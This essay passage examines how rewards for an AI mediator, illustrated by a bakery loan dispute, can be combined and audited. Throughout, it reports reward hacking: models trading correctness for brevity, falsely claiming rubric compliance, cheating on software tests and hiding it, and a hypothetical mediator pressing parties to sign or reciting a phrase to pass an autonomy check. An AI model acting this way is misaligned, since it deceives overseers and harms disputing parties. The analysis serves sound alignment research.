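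Even a goal that the reward includes can lose out to an easier one. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, rewarded models for answering maths problems correctly and for keeping their answers short. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, one model learned to reply with just "1", though the correct answer is 4. Another model solved 22 percent of problems within four tries when the two rewards were added together, and 58 percent when it got credit for brevity only if the answer was also right.

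The same arithmetic can apply to the bakery. Suppose the model gets one point for a signature within the hour and one for terms that fit the facts. If it splits the difference, it always gets the signature and the terms fit the facts 10 percent of the time, which earns 1.1 points on average. If it checks the records first, the terms fit the facts 91 percent of the time but it gets the signature only 10 percent of the time, which earns 1.01, so the model learns to split the difference.

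Models can also raise their scores by claiming to have met a goal when they haven't. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the required explanation. Its average score was 0.83, but fell to 0.42 when the judge had instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text. An AI mediator could similarly learn to say "now that you have both been fully heard" even when the parties haven't been.

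These experiments mostly used small models, but the largest developers have had similar trouble. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to replies that mentioned creatures such as goblins. Models trained with that reward model learned to mention such creatures, OpenAI used their replies to train further models, and several ended up mentioning goblins excessively. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other publicly tested model and tried to hide it. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model in one set of hacking exercises sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear link to how capable the model was.

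*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This may make them better mediators, but it does not solve the problem of omitted goals, because a mediator that spends the whole hour settling terms is doing what the developer rewarded, not cheating.

### Where help turns into harm

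A developer could fairly object that imperfect measures usually work. Karwowski and colleagues optimized many proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids where an agent looks for a way to the far corner. The true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 percent of their experiments. When ProMediAgent's developers rewarded only progress toward a resolution, its behaviour score also rose slightly.

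Random error in a measure is not enough to cause harm. Gao and colleagues work through the case where a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, an extra

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

points of real quality. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the measured improvement is real. The developer gets less than the score promises, but never ends up worse off by pushing it higher.

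Competition for resources is different because moving time to one activity can help at first and then do harm. In the 60-minute example, one more minute is worth about 1/(2√*t*) to an activity that already has *t* minutes. At the start, that is 0.16 points for closing terms and 0.10 for each of the others, so moving a minute to closing helps. At 20 minutes each, the values are equal, and moving any more time to closing does harm. Once closing takes more than about 31 minutes, the session is worse than it was before training.

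Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if a system wastes nothing, rewarding the features that currently add the most value for the resources they use will help at first. So the starting point matters as much as the reward. If the mediator had begun with 30 minutes on closing terms and 15 on each of the others, the same reward would have done harm from the first step.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes research on whether very high scores come mainly from excellent results or from large errors in the measure. Further optimization keeps helping if excellent results are the more common cause, but it becomes useless and then harmful if large errors are. Mediation is probably at risk of the second outcome. There is a limit to how good a deal Ana and Ben can reach, but a persuasive model may be able to make a very bad deal look just as good to them.

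More capable systems are better at finding such errors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes will produce a catastrophe, while one with the right limits on its capability will produce something valuable. The paper is concerned with far worse outcomes than an unfair loan settlement, but a similar pattern is plausible in mediation. A less capable model rewarded for signatures may have to become a better mediator to get them, while a very capable one may be able to manipulate Ben into signing.

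A developer can't tell from the reward when this point has come. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training score peaked at or near the end, but the stronger judges' scores had peaked around the middle. A developer who rewards a mediator only for closing terms would have the same problem, and would need to measure how well the mediator listens and checks facts to know when to stop training.

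## Ways to combine the objectives in training

If training neglects whatever the reward leaves out, the natural remedy is to put more goals into the reward. The developer then has to decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. Consider three ways the bakery dispute might end:

- **A, a quick split.** The mediator presses both partners in caucus until they sign for $6,000.
- **B, a dropped claim.** The mediator reads the bank record and advises Ana to drop the claim, and she does.
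- **C, no deal yet.** Both partners have seen the record and heard each other out, but they go home without an agreement.

The table scores each ending from 0 to 10. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | Settlement | Perceived fairness | Later relations | Truth | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

B gets only 4 for fairness because Ana thinks the mediator took Ben's side. C scores below 10 for truth because the claim is still unresolved.

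A developer could turn these scores into a reward in several ways.

| Design | A | B | C | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness ratings alone | 8 | 4 | 7 | A |
| Equal sum | 25 | 32 | 32 | B and C tie |
| Sum with settlement doubled | 35 | 42 | 32 | B |
| Product | 720 | 6,400 | 0 | B |
| Floors of 5 on truth and autonomy | Fails both | Fails on autonomy | Passes | C |

The scores never change, yet each ending comes out on top at least once.

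### Weighted sums

Developers typically use a weighted sum. They train a reward model for each goal, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results, as *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes. This assumes that a gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate. C beats B by 3 points on fairness, 4 on relations and 5 on autonomy, but loses by 2 on truth and 10 on settlement, so with equal weights the two tie.

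The tie is a problem because training reinforces both endings equally. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, call this profile aliasing and argue that training then favours whichever goals are easiest to improve. They rewarded a model for correct maths answers, proper formatting and short replies. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the part for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, properly formatted answers that were more often wrong. For an AI mediator, the easiest goal to improve is probably getting the parties to sign an agreement.

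Yuan and colleagues' remedy adjusts the weights during training, raising them for goals that lag, fluctuate or stop improving. One model averaged 56 percent accuracy on three maths tests before training, 38 percent after training with fixed weights and 61 percent after training with adjusted weights. Its average across all three goals was lower with adjusted weights (67 against 75), because formatting and brevity were worse. A developer who looked only at that average would have chosen the fixed-weight version, despite its lower maths accuracy.

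Changing a weight can also harm a goal that the reward still counts. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove that a small training step improves a goal if the model's higher-scoring attempts also tend to do better on that goal, meaning that the goal's score has a positive covariance with the total. If the three bakery endings are equally common, the covariance between autonomy and the equal sum is +5.4, so training improves autonomy. Doubling the weight on settlement changes the covariance to −6.8, so training reduces autonomy even though each point of autonomy still adds a point to the reward.

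Lu and Jiang tested nine established ways of combining rewards, and one of their own, on three small models. In 19 of 30 runs on a maths test, accuracy fell well below its peak while another goal improved. Eighteen of those runs used two closely related models. On the third model, only the plain weighted sum caused the problem. A developer therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether the goals will conflict, and has to test the formula on their own model.

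Long checklists have the same weakness as sums. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a reply that misses a critical item can recover the lost points by satisfying easier ones. An AI mediator could skip the bank record and regain the points by thanking both partners and summarizing their interests. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) reports an example in which a model's total checklist score kept rising while its conciseness score steadily fell. One solution is to group items and give the model no points for a group unless it satisfies every item in it.

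### Products

Multiplying the scores means that success on one goal can't compensate for complete failure on another. *GTAlign* (2025) balances the interests of a user and an AI system by taking the square root of the product of their two scores, which is zero if either score is zero.

In the bakery example, multiplying the scores rightly lowers A's total for its 1 on truth, but it also gives C a 0 because the partners haven't settled. If the developer gave C 2 points for settlement because the partners now disagree about much less, C's product would be 2 × 7 × 8 × 8 × 9, or 8,064, and C would beat B. So the choice between B and C depends on whether the developer scores "no deal yet" as 0 or 2, and a developer might decide that without much thought.

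Multiplying the scores also gives a large reward for superficial improvements to the lowest score. If the mediator in ending A asks, "Does either of you have any paperwork?" and moves on, a generous judge might raise truth from 1 to 2. That would double the reward, even though the partners still sign for $6,000.

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a model with a reward rule that treats failure to agree the same way. Two copies of the model took opposing roles, such as cutting costs and maximizing quality, and discussed a dilemma for up to seven rounds. If an LLM judge found no agreement, the reward was zero. Otherwise, a judge scored the final plan from 0 to 5 on how far it expanded people's ability to understand, act and support one another. Over training, the share of discussions that reached agreement rose from about 91 to 97 percent, and the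 average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9.

Another LLM judge preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original model's in roughly 60 percent of the comparisons where it had a consistent preference. But Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. Their rule would give no reward for ending C, so training would not encourage a mediator to let the partners go home and think.

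*Projection Optimization* (2025) describes a family of rules that ranges from the plain sum, through the product, to the worst score alone. B wins here under all of these rules except the plain sum, mainly because C has a zero.

The developer also has to combine the two partners' scores within each goal. B's 4 for fairness could be the average of a 7 from Ben and a 1 from Ana. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests borrowing rules from welfare economics, such as Nash's product or an egalitarian rule, which uses the worst-off person's score. The egalitarian rule would give B a 1 for fairness, which seems closer to what happened to Ana.

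### Floors

A floor sets a minimum for one goal that the system must meet however well it does on the others. A floor suits autonomy, which works better as a limit than as something to maximize. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that maximizes one main goal while enforcing lower bounds on the rest, and reports that it did better than the alternatives in tests on small language models.

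To use floors, a developer must know how much is enough and be able to measure it accurately near the floor. B misses the autonomy floor by one point. If that floor were 4, B would pass, and a developer whose main goal was settlement would get B instead of C.

In training, a floor often applies only to the average across sessions. Suppose the main goal is settlement, and autonomy must average at least 5. A model can meet this requirement by ending four in five disputes like B, which scores 4 on autonomy, and the fifth like C, which scores 9, since 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5. Most partners then get less autonomy than the floor was meant to guarantee.

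Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, make this criticism of a standard method for training models to be harmless. They train a model to produce harm less often than a reference model at every level of severity. They report that its replies were less harmful than those from the standard method and about as helpful. For a mediator, the reference might be the model before training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty that is easier to tune, but the penalty applies only when the average breaks the limit, so it would also allow the four-in-five arrangement.

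Applying the floor to each session avoids this problem but can slow learning. If almost every early session fails, almost every session earns zero, and the model has little to learn from. A soft floor helps because a near miss costs less than a disaster. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, replace a score *r* with one of two values. The version that worked best in their tests uses

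- ln(*r* − floor + 1) if the score is above the floor, so that further gains are worth less and less;
- penalty × (*r* − floor) if the score is at or below the floor.

With a floor of 5 and a penalty of 2 for truth and autonomy, and the other scores unchanged, the totals are 9.0 for A, 17.8 for B and 18.0 for C, so C wins narrowly. If the penalty were 1, B would win by 18.8 to 18.0.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied this formula to the harmlessness score when training a small Google model. Excluding ties, an LLM judge found its replies less harmful than those of a model trained on a plain sum in 75 percent of comparisons. The two models were about equally helpful.

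The obvious way to game a floor is to do the minimum needed to meet it. A model might learn that the judge gives a 5 for autonomy whenever the transcript includes "you are both free to leave", and include that phrase just before pressing Ben to sign. Developers can make this harder by requiring several signs of autonomy.

A reward can also have a ceiling. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method in which developers find the score at which a reward stops tracking quality, then train the model only up to that score. In the 60-minute example, the mediator would get no further credit for closing terms after spending 20 minutes on it. To find the ceiling, developers need a better measure of quality than the reward itself.

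None of these formulas corrects for scoring a dispute too early. Ana and Ben might come back on Thursday and settle with the record disclosed, which would be better than A, B or C. If the developer scores the whole dispute instead of each session, C no longer has to count as a failure.

### Rewarding conduct

A developer can also reward what the mediator does, regardless of how the dispute ends. For example, the developer might reward asking both partners for solutions before suggesting any, asking what each could show a judge, and telling them that they can stop. Asking for solutions is a good candidate because in the Maryland studies it was associated with more agreements and no clear harm.

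Conduct scores are available immediately and can identify which moves helped. Anantaprayoon and colleagues gave each discussion a single score, and they acknowledge that this made it hard to credit particular moves. If a mediator speaks 40 times before the partners reach a good agreement, a reward for the outcome credits a clumsy joke as much as a helpful question.

The GUIDE facilitator shows how to assign credit more precisely. Each time it decides whether to speak, it lists the playbook rules it relied on, and Liu and colleagues use an LLM judge's explanations to label each one helpful, harmful or neutral. The judge also compared the finished playbook's choices with those of a facilitator following the researchers' prompts. It preferred the playbook's choice in 61 to 65 percent of the comparisons involving rules that favoured one focused question to one person, or a question over a ready-made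 number. A mediator following these rules would ask Ben what he could offer, rather than propose $6,000 itself.

Rules about staying quiet did even better, winning 74 to 84 percent of the time. With real groups, the new facilitator used 29 percent fewer words than the old one. But the judge assessed each moment separately, so it could approve every silence in a conversation where the facilitator should have spoken at some point. The playbook also sometimes allowed a quick consensus that the judge would have questioned, the kind of mistake that leads to ending A.

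This design assumes that good conduct causes good outcomes. The Maryland studies can't establish that, because the mediators may have asked for solutions mainly in disputes that were already going well. A model could also score well on conduct by asking, "What would each of you suggest?", then ignoring the answers and proposing $6,000. So the score should also depend on whether the partners' answers affected what the mediator said next.

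### Waiting for later outcomes

The most direct way to train for good relations is to ask Ana and Ben a year later how they are getting on. By then, the developer will probably have replaced the model that mediated their dispute, and many people won't answer. In the Maryland custody study, the researchers reached fewer than half the parents after six months.

Even complete answers would be hard to learn from. Ana and Ben may be on good terms because the mediator was skilful, or because they hired someone to do the four o'clock shift. Suppose good mediation raises the chance of good relations a year later from 50 to 60 percent, and half of all sessions are good. Then about 55 percent of the disputes that turn out well, or 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), had good mediation, and the other 45 percent of the reward goes to sessions that made no difference.

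Simulated hindsight, as in RLHS, removes the wait for real follow-ups but adds the simulator's errors. Real follow-ups are probably more useful for correcting a faster measure than as the reward itself. Every six months, the developer could check which scores from the day of the session predicted good relations later, and give those scores more weight.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give some theoretical support for this. In their model, an incomplete reward that never changes can eventually do great harm, but a person who revises it at regular intervals to reflect current conditions can keep gaining from it. In the 60-minute example, the developer would reward closing terms until the mediator spent 20 minutes on it, then reward something else. This works only if each revision comes before the damage, and a follow-up after a year may be too late.

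### Letting the parties choose

Ana and Ben could also say at the start what they want from mediation, and developers wouldn't need to train a new model for every answer. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a single model to follow whatever weights a user specifies, while *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) looks for a small set of models that covers many possible weightings. A short menu would probably suit most people better than five sliders, since few of them will know what percentage weight to give an objective such as autonomy.

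The partners may choose different weights. For example, Ana might put 40 percent on settlement and Ben 40 percent on later relations, with each dividing the rest equally among the other four goals.

| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 6.3 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Ben's | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Average of the two | 5.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

B scores highest with Ana's weights, and C scores highest with Ben's. B also scores highest with the average of their weights, so only Ana gets the outcome she would have chosen alone. They would have to negotiate about the goals before they could negotiate about the loan, although that conversation might help them.

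Weighted sums also limit what the parties can ask for. For example, one style of mediation might score 10 on settlement and 0 on relations, another 0 and 10, and a balanced one 4 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme styles gets at least 5 and beats the balanced one. Multiplying the two scores instead would rank the balanced style first.

A more serious difficulty is that people choose their goals before they know the facts. Ben might give truth a low weight because he thinks nobody can prove anything, even though his bank records show that he repaid the loan. If he had never repaid it, he might give truth a low weight because he knew that. The parties should therefore not be able to remove the floors. They could choose between speed and a longer conversation about how they work together, but neither could choose to keep the other uninformed.

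### Keeping some measures out of training

A developer can't tell from the reward alone when a model is exploiting it, but can keep some measures out of training and use them only as an audit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends keeping records of what the model did and reading them separately from any score. A developer reading a mediator's records might find that it always asks about the bank and never uses the answer.

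In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show that an audit by a stronger judge can catch a decline that the training judge misses. They trained a model on medical questions, using a cheap LLM judge for the reward. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much, graded the model on separate test questions. The cheap judge's score climbed to 72 percent, so a developer with only that judge would have kept training. But the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600.

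Yang and colleagues also tried hiding a random 30 to 50 percent of the checklist from the reward at each step, so that the model could not rely on any one item. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without this change and 16 to 18 points with it. This improvement takes little effort, but it doesn't replace the audit.

The best measures to leave out of an AI mediator's training and save for an audit are those a model could easily learn to fake, such as each party's ability to restate the deal. The audit should also compare the terms that different ethnic groups get in similar disputes, given the results from Albuquerque. It gives less protection if the developer tries hundreds of versions and releases whichever does best on the audit, because the developer is then optimizing for the audit too.

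Audits can also mislead as a model improves. Suppose a session is good only if someone checks the records and both partners are free to leave, and one LLM judge scores only the records. The developer tests this judge by measuring how often it ranks a good session above a bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Early on, the judge does well because most bad sessions are those where nobody checked the records. Once the mediator always checks them, sessions are bad only when a partner isn't free to leave. The judge correctly gives these sessions the same full marks for records as good ones, so the test makes it look no better than guessing.

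*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that even a perfect judge of this kind scores 1 − *q*/2, where *q* is the share of bad sessions that pass on the point it checks. In one of the paper's maths tests, a perfect format checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.52 as the model learned the format. In another task, retraining such a checker on the improved model's output made it worse at catching the original failure. The paper recommends testing each judge on the failure it is meant to catch and keeping examples of that failure. A developer should therefore save old transcripts in which the mediator ignored the bank record, even after it stops doing so.

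### Different disputes

The best weights probably depend on the dispute. The table applies the bakery's scores to three other kinds of dispute. This is crude, but it shows how much the choice of weights matters.

| Dispute | Change from equal weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off refund | Leave out later relations | 22 | 28 | 24 |
| Separated parents | Double later relations | 28 | 36 | 40 |
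| Discrimination claim | Double truth | 26 | 42 | 40 |
| Discrimination claim | Double truth and autonomy | 29 | 46 | 49 |

In a refund dispute, the buyer and seller will probably never deal with each other again, and a long conversation may take more time than the item is worth. The platform often has the order and delivery records, so training can set a high floor on truth. Once the system meets that floor, a quick settlement is a reasonable goal. But small errors add up across thousands of cases, as with the landlord who kept $400 from every tenant, so the audit should look for patterns across disputes as well as checking single ones.

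Separated parents may have to deal with each other until their children grow up, which justifies more weight on relations and more patience with ending C. Developers also have a better chance of using later outcomes here, because the effects last for years. The Charlottesville trial suggests that they shouldn't penalize changes to the agreement. The mediator must screen for abuse before any of these scores matter. The children give no ratings, so someone else has to consider their interests.

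The discrimination claim shows why a heavier weight on truth may not be enough. That weight makes B score highest, and in B the mediator advises the employee to drop her claim. Even if the advice is right, she has good reason to distrust it if her employer is paying the mediator, as in the Postal Service program. Doubling the weight on autonomy as well makes C score highest. A floor on autonomy, with legal advice from someone independent of the employer, would protect her more reliably.

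The table also has no column for her colleagues, whom the same supervisor may be treating the same way. Fiss would say that a private settlement leaves them out. Changing the weights can't fix this, because weights apply only to goals that someone has scored. Some of these claims should probably go to court.

### Who should set the weights

The parties have the strongest claim to choose the weights, because they live with the result and the Model Standards already give them choices about how the process runs. But they can't judge how the weights would affect a model they have never used, and one party may want weights that hurt the other.

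Courts answer to the public and can impose minimum standards on every mediator they use. They also want to clear their caseload, so a court that set the weights by itself might well double the weight on settlement.

Platforms know their disputes well and hold most of the evidence, but they have a financial interest in keeping some customers happier than others. The American Arbitration Association's *Quantifying AI's Impact on Dispute Resolution* reports a warning from Colin Rule, a specialist in online dispute resolution, that even well-intentioned systems can "put a thumb on the scale". He based this on early settlement platforms, where seemingly minor design choices had affected outcomes.

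Developers who try to stay neutral by giving objectives equal weights can still favor one of them. Suppose settlement and fairness have equal weights, but settlement scores either 0 or 10 while nearly everyone rates fairness between 8 and 9. Reaching a settlement can then change the reward by 10 points, while differences in fairness usually change it by at most 1, so settlement effectively counts ten times as much. To see this, an outsider needs the scales and the typical range of scores as well as the weights.

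A reasonable arrangement would have courts and professional bodies set minimum standards for truth, autonomy and safety that no platform or party could lower. Once those standards were met, the parties would choose among the goals. Developers would publish how they turn the scores into a reward. Rule has proposed independent bodies to test such systems, perhaps within the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution. These bodies would need their own test disputes, including some with an unread bank record, and would have to keep them secret from the developers.
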